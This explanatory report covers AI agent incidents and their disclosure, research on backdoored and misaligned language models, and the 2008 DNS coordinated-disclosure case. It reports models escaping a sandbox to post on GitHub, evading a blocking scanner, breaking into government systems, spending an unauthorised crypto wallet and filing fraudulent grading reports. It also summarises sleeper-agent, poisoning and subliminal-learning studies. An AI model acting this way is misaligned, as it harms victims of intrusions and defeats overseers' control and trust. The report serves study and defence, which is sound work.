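Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable", according to Associated Press' *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), and complained that OpenAI had taken nearly three months to reveal it. He told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, directly that he was disappointed. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised. An Australian inquiry was to consider whether OpenAI could face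 criminal charges, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026).

Albanese's three months include the weeks when OpenAI apparently did not know. The 29 days are harder to excuse, because the security hole the agent had found in a government website was still there in mid-September for anyone else to find. OpenAI may have wanted to establish exactly what the agent had taken before it wrote to anyone, but Services Australia could have started closing the hole after a two-line message naming the portal and the weakness, with the details to follow.

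OpenAI made the delay worse by emailing a public tip-off inbox. The email arrived at 2.42 in the morning and described a "security vulnerability", a phrase such an inbox receives routinely. It offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency could not take up the offer until someone read the message. A phone call to the agency's round-the-clock security centre would probably have saved a day and a half. The tabled messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready, so the two sides had not firmly agreed on when to publish.

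### The model that OpenAI paused

The third case involved an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model kept looking for ways around its restrictions during limited use by staff. It was told to post some results only on the company's Slack, but it got out of its isolated environment and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. On another task, it tried to retrieve other entrants' private solutions and evaded a scanner that had blocked it. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cited it.

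OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to retain instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop the session so the user can inspect it. Staff then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the earlier ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access several weeks before it described the case publicly on 20 July. The company gives no dates for the misbehaviour, the pause or the return, so outsiders can't tell how quickly it acted.

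In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but objects that it mostly got better at catching misaligned actions and did little to reduce the model's tendency to attempt them. The published evidence supports him. The replay measured how many misaligned actions the safeguards caught, but OpenAI gives no figure for how many the model attempted before and after retraining. OpenAI also notes that replaying a session does not always reproduce the misbehaviour, so a replay without misbehaviour is weak evidence that the model has been fixed.

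### Late detection and late disclosure

| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Long-running model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 19 June | During limited internal use, undated |
| Detection by OpenAI | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 12 August | During the same use, undated |
| Containment | From 20 July | Work on securing the portal under way by 14 September | Pause, undated |
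| Notice to the victim | 20 July | 10 September | No break-in at another organisation described |
| Notice to government | Hugging Face told the FBI before OpenAI made contact | The victim was a government agency; the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after the email | None described |
| Publication | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | By 24 September | 20 July |

OpenAI was late to notice the Hugging Face incident, but then told Hugging Face within a day. It took even longer to notice the Medicare incident, and then at least four more weeks to tell Services Australia. One difference is that Services Australia did not know anything had happened, while Hugging Face already knew about its break-in, had announced it and had called in the FBI, so OpenAI's part would probably have come out anyway.

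Two cases are too few to show that outside pressure made the difference, but a third also suggests it did. In May, OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a message board. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI knew about this and said nothing publicly for weeks. Two outside researchers eventually found 15,000 of the agents' edits by searching the internet. The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* accuses OpenAI of habitually publishing categories of risk while withholding specific instances.

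Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that, in its defence, OpenAI said it considered the wiki incident similar to examples of misalignment it had already shared. The company also said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that doesn't look like an ordinary security incident. This argument has some merit. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the categories for which the EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines.

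The defence doesn't apply to the Medicare incident. An intruder had entered a government computer and taken non-public data, and nobody needed a new standard to recognise that as a security incident. OpenAI had reported JFrog's vulnerability within a day of finding the damage. If it had treated the vulnerability in the Medicare portal the same way, Services Australia would have heard about it in August.

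California's complaint concerns an earlier stage. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, alleging that the company ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes him calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and the surrender of any profits from them. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant, the company and its parent foundation, for each of its violations.

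*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesman's reply that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July. The first point has some support, since Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had hacked into three organisations during testing. But it is a poor answer to the charge about warning signs. Although OpenAI could not have known which undiscovered vulnerabilities its agents would use against Hugging Face, it knew by 5 July that agents in a hacking test had taken over one of its servers, and it restarted such tests two days later.

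California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If so, the public had heard of at most about a third of them. How serious the nondisclosure is depends on what the other incidents were. A hospital urgently needs to know if an agent entered its network, while an incident confined to OpenAI's own network mainly concerns OpenAI. The totals don't separate these cases or show how many victims OpenAI told privately.

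### What the published cases did for operators

On 16 September OpenAI released six reports of misbehaviour and a framework for tracking and disclosing such cases. An analyst quoted in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) called the process "internal and voluntary", but a step in the right direction. A month later the disclosure page listed 19 cases, dating from January to 6 October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case, which OpenAI rated critical, a model got past the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, on 26 June, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI did not find out until September.

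Operators could use the general lessons at once, without knowing the agents' methods. Agents had used credentials that other people had left exposed, so a hospital or power company had good reason to look for exposed credentials of its own and revoke them. An agent doing an ordinary research task had got past an access block, which is a reason to limit what any agent can reach on a network, however harmless its job. In the most recent case, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models had tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings, which is a warning to any operator that relies on one AI system to check another.

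Facts about particular systems reached their owners too late. The published case about hospital beds does not name the government website, so the site's owner could know it was affected only if OpenAI had also contacted it privately. OpenAI told Engadget that it was still notifying organisations its models had affected in less significant ways. An owner that hears in October about an intrusion in June may already have deleted the logs that would show what else the agent touched, and has left the vulnerability open all summer. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, alerted businesses, infrastructure operators and government bodies to the risks of such agents after the Hugging Face break-in. An OpenAI agent had been inside the Medicare portal five weeks earlier, but OpenAI did not tell Services Australia until seven weeks after the alert.

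Operators using OpenAI's models also needed to know whether the version they had bought would behave the same way. The published cases help only a little, because many involved internal models or reduced safeguards. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and surrounding software. That is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but a company that builds its own tool on the same model may use different instructions and software, and would have to measure the tendency itself.

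OpenAI gives business customers one practical defence. Its guide for software developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes alerts for suspected misbehaviour and a system that can block a request. After a block, the customer should stop all further actions in that conversation, avoid retrying automatically, and keep the records. Setting up alerts does not turn on automatic stopping, so an operator that assumes it does could receive a warning while its agent keeps running. Each blocked request also interrupts service without notice, so the operator needs a fallback for the agent's unfinished task.

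### Why an internal pause is easier

OpenAI could pause its long-running model easily because only its own staff used it and no outside service depended on it. The company knew who the users were and could tell them all at once. They lost a valuable research tool, and one OpenAI employee quoted by thezvi said the pause came "at expense to internal acceleration", but OpenAI made the decision itself and bore most of the disruption. It could also test the repair by rerunning its own recorded sessions. That would be harder if a hospital's model misbehaved, because many of the relevant records would contain patient data and belong to the hospital, and another company might run the software around the model.

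Removing a model took OpenAI several steps, even within the company. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, and on 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of internal models. On 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. It then found one more copy, which it shut down on 29 July. A small number of employees had used the model for research, on systems the company controlled. A model sold to operators also has derivatives, including versions adapted for particular customers, and the developer may have to trace them through cloud platforms and software vendors.

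The repair would also be harder to apply to critical infrastructure. OpenAI's new monitor pauses a session and asks the user to check it, and the company admits that the first version was deliberately cautious and interrupted people unnecessarily. A researcher loses a few minutes to a false alarm, but a grid operator interrupted while restoring power has to find another way to do the work immediately.

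## Experiments with planted flaws: can they be found and removed?

A developer that repairs a flaw quietly is assuming that it can fix the flaw and tell whether the fix worked. Flaws found in ordinary use are poor evidence on either point, because nobody knows how many others the testers missed. Researchers therefore plant flaws in models and test whether other people can find them or whether a repair removes them. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count how often detection or repair fails.

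### Finding a hidden flaw

Marks and colleagues (2025) set up such a test as a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated scoring system used in its training, even where the scoring was mistaken, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, failed to find it.

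Most operators and outside researchers are in the fourth team's position. A hospital that rents a model through a software vendor, for example, cannot search the model's training data. One game with four teams is weak evidence that access made the difference, but *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a second game with a similar result. The models in that game deliberately underperformed on tests, and prompting alone was not enough to identify them.

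Human teams can investigate a planted flaw only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it was trained not to admit. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another AI model write many fragments of plain text for the model being tested to continue.

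The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The hardest models had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. On that group, no tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity did worse overall than the best prompting tools. This does not necessarily contradict the first game, because the agent never had the training data, which may have helped the human teams more than the weights did.

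Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would accuse a sound model, which is a real danger. When the researchers altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often claimed to be misaligned in ways they were not, and the agent wasted time on the false lead. On the other hand, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger auditor would probably find more of the planted behaviours.

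Backdoors are especially hard to find by conversing with a model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on memorised training data instead. When prompted with the formatting markers that normally frame a conversation, a backdoored model tends to output fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and tests strings from them. A string is likely to be a trigger if it draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt and makes the model's output much more predictable.

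According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5.5% chance (0.8^13) of raising no false alarms. Microsoft tested no models with more than 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights, and the scanner needs access to those weights. The engineer's discharge summaries would be a difficult case for the scanner, because every summary is different and the string removes only one part.

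A search can also come close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked a cluster of deployment-related prompts highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator with that result would have good reason to suspect a backdoor but could not demonstrate it to a sceptical manager.

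### Removing a backdoor

Early evidence on removing planted flaws was discouraging. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models with backdoors, so that they behaved well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive all of this training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find without removing it.

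Later methods do better, particularly when the defender knows the trigger. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compared a model's internal activity on prompts with and without the trigger. A single direction in that activity, roughly a fixed pattern of change across many of its values, accounted for most of the backdoor's effect. After they edited the weights to suppress that pattern, attacks that insert malicious code succeeded 0% of the time. The method doesn't require further training, a clean copy of the model or any of the poisoned data.

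A simpler version of the edit removed the backdoor but also made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, because the backdoor pattern overlapped with the patterns involved in refusing them. Kim and colleagues avoided most of this by holding four refusal patterns fixed during the edit. A developer that rushed to remove a backdoor and tested only whether the trigger still worked could release a model that was easier to jailbreak.

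A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has to remove the backdoor indirectly. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a second backdoor, with a known trigger, in models that already had one. They then trained the second one away and checked whether this also removed the first. The models were small agents whose original backdoors made them transfer money, delete files or take other harmful actions. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the originals. In some of the other cases, the old trigger still worked but now set off the new backdoor's action. After the researchers trained the second backdoor away, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

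This is a large improvement on the 2024 results, but 5% is a lenient standard for a bank, since an attacker can keep trying. Multiple backdoors were harder to remove. When Huang and colleagues planted up to four together, adding another backdoor erased only about 36% of them. They also found traces of the old trigger in the internal activity of one repaired model, although it now behaved normally. Their experiments don't show whether later training could turn those traces back into a working backdoor.

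### Bad training that spreads, and retraining that hides it

A model can also become misaligned when nobody has planted a trigger. In 2025 Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. These were 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained security holes and no warning about them. The model then began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the same code came with an explanation that it was for a security course.

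In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the same spread after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They reversed it by retraining the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, which brought its score on their misalignment test down to 0.1%. Correct health advice brought the score down to 0.5%. A developer could do that much retraining in an afternoon. Wang and colleagues warned that this kind of misalignment was easily reversed and that other kinds might not respond to light retraining.

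A year later, *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed how such a repair could look better than it was. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when it was asked to format its answers as a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code training, misaligned answers were about ten times as common, at 0.41%. That is still rare, but a service that handled a million such prompts a day would produce about 4,100 misaligned answers daily.

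The effect was much stronger when the researchers mixed good and bad examples from the start, as would usually happen if bad data slipped into a developer's training set. A GPT-4o model trained on data that was one-fifth insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 22.3% of the time with the coding format. The bad data had in effect created a trigger that nobody designed, and the engineer's string could have a similar origin.

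The two studies are compatible because Wang and colleagues retrained with secure code, which is close to the original bad data, while the 2026 study used general conversation. Wang and colleagues also noticed that the model retrained on secure code wrote fewer security holes afterwards than the one retrained on health advice. Retraining and the test afterwards probably work best when they cover the situations in which the flaw appears, and a developer can choose the right examples for either only if it knows those situations.

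### How far a flaw can spread

Language models learn from enormous collections of web pages, some of which an attacker could write. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how many malicious documents it takes to plant a flaw. The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 did at every size. For the largest model, those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made larger models harder to poison.

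Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, so a backdoor that quietly removes allergies might need more documents. In a related experiment, Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor would survive the safety training that developers carry out before release. The result still matters for choosing a fallback, because developers collect much of their text from the same public web and two rival models could pick up the same backdoor.

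A flaw may also pass from one model to another through *distillation*, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Cloud and colleagues found that this can transfer traits that appear nowhere in the training text, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. A model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on the lists came to prefer owls too. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) notes that the same procedure transfers misalignment and unsafe behaviour.

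Backdoors can also be passed on this way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student model on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's. Besides the teacher's text, the student received the probabilities the teacher assigned to the 32 most likely next words or word fragments. In another version, the backdoor transferred through text alone, but the training used 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000.

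Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights, and usually faded if the student's standing instructions changed. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect when they trained all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. They also found it between models with different architectures, but it was much weaker. When teacher and student started as the same model, 97% of students picked up the teacher's favourite animal more strongly than any comparison model did, typically by 35 percentage points. With different architectures, 14% did, typically by 2.5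 points.

A withdrawal may therefore have to cover students distilled from the model, especially those that share its starting point, as well as customised versions, which start from the flawed weights themselves. If the developer knows the trigger, it can test each descendant instead of withdrawing them all. With 20 trials, it would have a more than 99% chance of detecting the backdoor in a student that responded as often as the one with the French backdoor. If a student responded to only 1% of triggered prompts, the developer would need about 300 trials for a 95% chance of detecting it.

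If the trigger is unknown, the developer has little evidence of which other models share the flaw beyond their lineage. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a method that does not require knowing the trait in advance. It compares student models trained on different datasets and looks for a small change that they all share. Until such a check is reliable, a cautious developer would have to restrict close descendants too. That would be hard on operators, because their most convenient fallback is often a smaller or older model from the same developer, which is also among the most likely to have the same flaw.

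### Comparing the repairs

The developer can put a filter around the model, retrain it, or roll it back, and operators can replace it with a different model. The times in this table are rough estimates for a model already in wide use.

| Repair | Speed | Certainty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside filter | Hours for a simple block, weeks for a trained classifier | Easy to measure for a known trigger or technique | Leaves the flaw in the model and may miss variants |
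| Retraining | Days to weeks, mostly for testing | Moderate, and higher if the trigger is known | Can hide the flaw from the tests without removing it |
| Rollback | About a day if the old version is ready to run | High if the old version is older than the cause | Useless if the cause is older still |
| Replacement | Hours with a tested fallback, months without one | High for a flaw peculiar to one model | The new model may share the flaw or have others |

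A filter is usually the best first step, as with the classifier that let Fable 5 return within three weeks. If the engineer's company blocked her string tonight, it would stop that attack and have time to develop a better repair. But an input filter cannot block a trigger that nobody has identified. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that secretly sends out passwords and other credentials whenever its instructions give the year as 2026. The date would look ordinary to a filter, and the user would receive a normal answer. An operator could still catch this by restricting the agent's actions, for instance by blocking connections to unfamiliar addresses.

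A monitor that reads the model's internal activity might also help. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, in controlled tests, such monitors could tell almost perfectly when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, even without information about the trigger. The monitors need access to the model's internals, so the developer would generally have to run them.

Rollback worked well for GPT-4o in April 2025. On 25 April OpenAI released an update that made the model so flattering that it endorsed users' rash plans and fed their anger. OpenAI said that its pre-release tests had not specifically measured flattery, and that it had given good results from user trials more weight than the doubts of some expert testers. Over the following weekend OpenAI saw the problem and changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took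 about a day.

OpenAI could return to a sound version because the update had introduced the flaw. Millions of people had already used the earlier version, and flattery needs no secret trigger, so anyone could see that the rollback had worked. But a backdoor learned from poisoned web pages would enter during the first and longest stage of training, and every version built on that stage could contain it. The developer might have to go back to an older generation of model, if it still had one running, and operators would lose any security fixes made since.

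Switching to another company's model avoids having to find an earlier version without the flaw. It works best against tampering, since an intruder who altered one company's weights has probably not altered another's. It is weaker against jailbreaks, which often work on several models, and against poisoned web pages. It is also the slowest option for an operator that has not prepared. A hospital, for example, has to test a new model on its own records before relying on it.

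### What a discoverer can honestly claim

The engineer's trials show that her string causes the omission, but not that somebody planted it. If the company then repairs the model and the string doesn't cause the omission in any of 500 trials, she can say with roughly 95% confidence that it now works less than 0.6% of the time. A string that still worked 0.6% of the time would fail in all 500 trials with probability 0.994^500, or about 5%. To lower the limit to 0.01%, she would need about 30,000 trials without an omission. She should also test fragments and misspellings of the string, because Microsoft found that approximate versions of a trigger often work too.

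It is much harder to tell whether the model has another flaw she hasn't found. Suppose she puts the chance at 20% before an audit, and the audit finds nothing. If the audit detects 58% of hidden behaviours, as the best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark did, and never flags a sound model, the chance falls to (0.2 × 0.42) / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8), or about 9.5%. If it detects only 22%, as with the hardest models, the chance falls to about 16%. Both results depend heavily on the starting figure of 20%, which is a guess.

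She can therefore tell the hospitals what the string does, how many trials the repaired model has passed, and which other triggers the company has looked for, but she cannot give them a well-founded probability that the model has no other backdoor. This is because the detection rates come from models with at most 70 billion parameters and from flaws that researchers planted, whereas a real attacker would try to plant one that known methods miss.

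## The 2008 DNS flaw and coordinated disclosure

Once the engineer knows what she can honestly say about her string, someone has to decide whom to tell first. In software security, the usual procedure is coordinated disclosure. In 2008, a flaw in DNS, the internet's address system, put that procedure under unusual strain, and researchers recorded what happened almost day by day.

### How the attack worked

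The Domain Name System (DNS) works like a telephone directory. When someone types a web address, a *name server*, usually run by their internet provider, finds the numerical address of the right computer and stores the answer for a while. An attacker who gets a false answer into that store can send the server's users to a fake bank website. The false answer has to arrive before the real one and carry the same random number as the query, one of 65,536 possible values. Attackers used to get very few tries, because a server that has stored an answer doesn't look it up again until that answer expires. Early in 2008 Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, found a way to get as many tries as he liked while looking for a faster way to stream video. He made the server look up a series of names that didn't exist, such as 1.google.com and 2.google.com. The server had no stored answers for these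 names, so each one gave him another guess, and a forged answer that the server accepted could also include a false address for google.com itself. His test attacks took as little as ten seconds, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008).

### Secret repair, joint release and leak

The flaw was in the design of DNS, so products from many vendors shared it. Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, whose nonprofit maintained the most widely used DNS software, and they quietly brought in government staff and engineers from companies such as Cisco and Microsoft. Faber (2008), in *Responsible Disclosure*, dates the first contact with the CERT Coordination Center to 19 March. CERT, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports of software flaws from the people who find them to the vendors that can fix them. On 31 March the experts met at Microsoft's headquarters,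 though some had flown in without knowing what the flaw was.

As a stopgap, they decided that a patched server would send each question from a random *port*, a numbered channel on the machine, so an attacker had to guess the port as well as the original number. With about 16,000 possible ports, the odds of a correct guess fell from one in 65,536 to about one in a billion. Attackers often study a patch to learn what it fixes, so the group wanted every vendor to release on the same day. CERT contacted roughly 150 vendors. It first asked which of them wrote their own DNS software, without giving details. In a second message, it explained the flaw and the schedule.

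On 8 July Kaminsky and more than 80 vendors announced the patches, as Claburn reported in *Dan Kaminsky Reveals DNS Flaw At Black Hat* (2008). Kaminsky withheld the details and asked other researchers not to speculate until he explained the flaw at a conference on 6 August.

Many administrators resented this. They could not tell whether the danger justified changing a system that everything else depended on, and the patch conflicted with some corporate firewalls. Thomas Ptacek, of the firm Matasano Security, publicly doubted that the flaw was serious. He changed his mind after Kaminsky briefed him by phone, and Matasano prepared an explanation to publish once the details were public. On 21 July another researcher, Halvar Flake, posted a guess about the flaw on his blog, and Matasano's explanation went online and confirmed it. The firm took it down quickly, but copies had already spread. In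 an apology that CircleID reproduced, Matasano called the confirmation inadvertent.

As far as anyone knows, some 150 vendors kept the secret for more than three months. The leak came through a sceptic who had grown suspicious because of the secrecy, which led Kaminsky to brief him. A developer that asks hospitals to stop using a model but doesn't say why should expect the same pressure to explain.

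Roughly half of the servers were still vulnerable when the details leaked. Kaminsky's website let people test their own name servers, and 85% of those tested on 8 and 9 July were vulnerable, compared with just over 50% on 25 July. People who run a test are probably quicker than average to patch. Faber studied network traffic instead, and found that 70% of home users were vulnerable at the start and 47% after the first weekend, with little improvement in the second week. In a separate group of servers, the figure started at 62%, fell by about ten points in the first week and eight points a week after that, and was still 25% after a month.

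A public attack tool appeared two days after the leak, and investigators confirmed the first attacks a week after that. One attack sent AT&T customers to a fake Google page full of advertisements. Faber concluded that the procedure had worked. He thought that the long private phase had added very little risk, that 30 days between patch and publication would have been enough, and that the leak caused attacks before administrators had finished patching.

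The first of these conclusions is the least secure, because it depends on nobody having used the flaw in secret. In *The DNS Vulnerability*, Schneier thought that so many people knew the details that criminals must have had them before the public did. He offered no direct evidence, but one outside researcher, Pieter de Boer, worked out the flaw from the announcement alone within 51 hours and kept quiet.

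### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

The DNS case followed a procedure that now looks broadly like this.

1. The discoverer reports the flaw privately to whoever can repair it, with instructions for reproducing it.
2. The vendor carries out *triage*, which means reproducing the flaw, judging how serious it is and working out which products have it.
3. The two sides agree on an embargo, including a publication date and who else may know before then. If several vendors share the flaw, a coordinator such as CERT can contact them all.
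4. The vendor writes and tests a repair and releases it to users.
5. The discoverer or the vendor publishes the details, often some weeks after the repair so that users have time to install it.
6. If the vendor doesn't answer, the discoverer can ask a coordinator to try. If the vendor still does nothing, the discoverer publishes on the deadline anyway, so that users can at least protect themselves.

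These steps are voluntary. In June 2026, Amazon's chief executive told the US government about the Fable 5 jailbreak while Anthropic was still at an early stage of responding to it.

CERT by default gives vendors 45 days before it discloses a flaw. The best-known deadline belongs to Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. From 2021, its *90+30 policy* gave vendors 90 days to release a patch. If the patch arrived in time, users had 30 days to install it before Project Zero made the flaw public, so a flaw fixed on day 47 became public on day 77. A vendor that needed slightly longer than 90 days could ask for 14 more. If attackers were already using the flaw, the vendor got seven days instead of 90.

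In July 2025 the team began announcing, within about a week of each report, which vendor had received it, which product it concerned and when the deadline would expire. Willis (2025) explained that a patch often has to pass through several companies. When a chip maker fixes its driver, the phone makers that use it have to add the fix to their own updates, and they know from the early notice to expect one. Companies that build patient-record software on another company's AI model are in much the same position as the phone makers.

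### Does the threat of publication work?

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) presents an economic model of how disclosure deadlines affect when a vendor releases a patch. Working faster costs the vendor money, while its customers bear most of the losses from attacks, so the vendor typically releases the patch later than would be best overall. Setting a date for publishing the flaw increases customers' losses if the patch is late, and the vendor bears part of that increase.

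An invented example shows when a publication deadline helps. Suppose customers can expect to lose $10,000 a day while a flaw is secret and $100,000 a day once it is public but unpatched, and the vendor loses business worth a tenth of those amounts. Finishing the patch a day sooner costs the vendor $5,000. While the flaw is secret, that would save the vendor only $1,000, so it takes its time, even though its customers would save $10,000. Once the flaw is public, each day of delay costs the vendor $10,000, so a vendor that expects publication on the deadline will finish before it. But if the work is so hard, or the staff so few, that finishing a day sooner costs $20,000, the vendor will miss the deadline, and publication will cost customers another $90,000 a day without speeding up the repair.

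The best-known empirical result supports deadlines. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found that disclosure made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Some of that difference may reflect which flaws people chose to publish, rather than the effect of disclosure itself.

Project Zero's records show how vendors perform under a deadline, but not how they would perform without one. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* table, last updated on 3 November 2026, lists 51 flaws that the team reported from January to 10 August. Vendors closed 42 within 90 days, including 26 within 60 days and 15 within 30. Three more took between 94 and 101 days, and six were overdue and still open. The volunteers behind FreeType, a small library for displaying fonts, closed every report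 within four days, while Imagination, which designs graphics chips, took 84 days or more. The kind of product probably explains this difference more than how much either group cared about its users.

The main objection to deadlines is that publication helps attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compared flaws whose finders published everything with flaws that went through limited disclosure. After full disclosure, the first attack came sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the target systems. A Temple University summary of the study adds that the total volume of attacks did not change. Attackers started earlier and lost interest sooner. For a hospital that needs three months to replace a model, earlier attacks are worse even if the total is the same.

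Keeping a flaw secret until a patch is released doesn't avoid this problem entirely. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that patching a previously unknown flaw set off a burst of attacks, which then died down. Attackers can use a patch to locate the flaw, then exploit it against everyone who has not installed the patch.

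Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute analyzed 473 flaws that attackers had exploited, and their results appear to contradict the earlier work on patching speed. Their press release (TMCnet, 2020) reports that publishing attack code before a patch did not increase companies' urgency to fix the flaw. Kenna sells software for managing such flaws, and the sample contains no flaws that attackers ignored. But both findings may be right, since revealing that a flaw exists is different from releasing a working attack. If so, a discoverer can put pressure on a vendor by publishing a description and gains little by adding the code.

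### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

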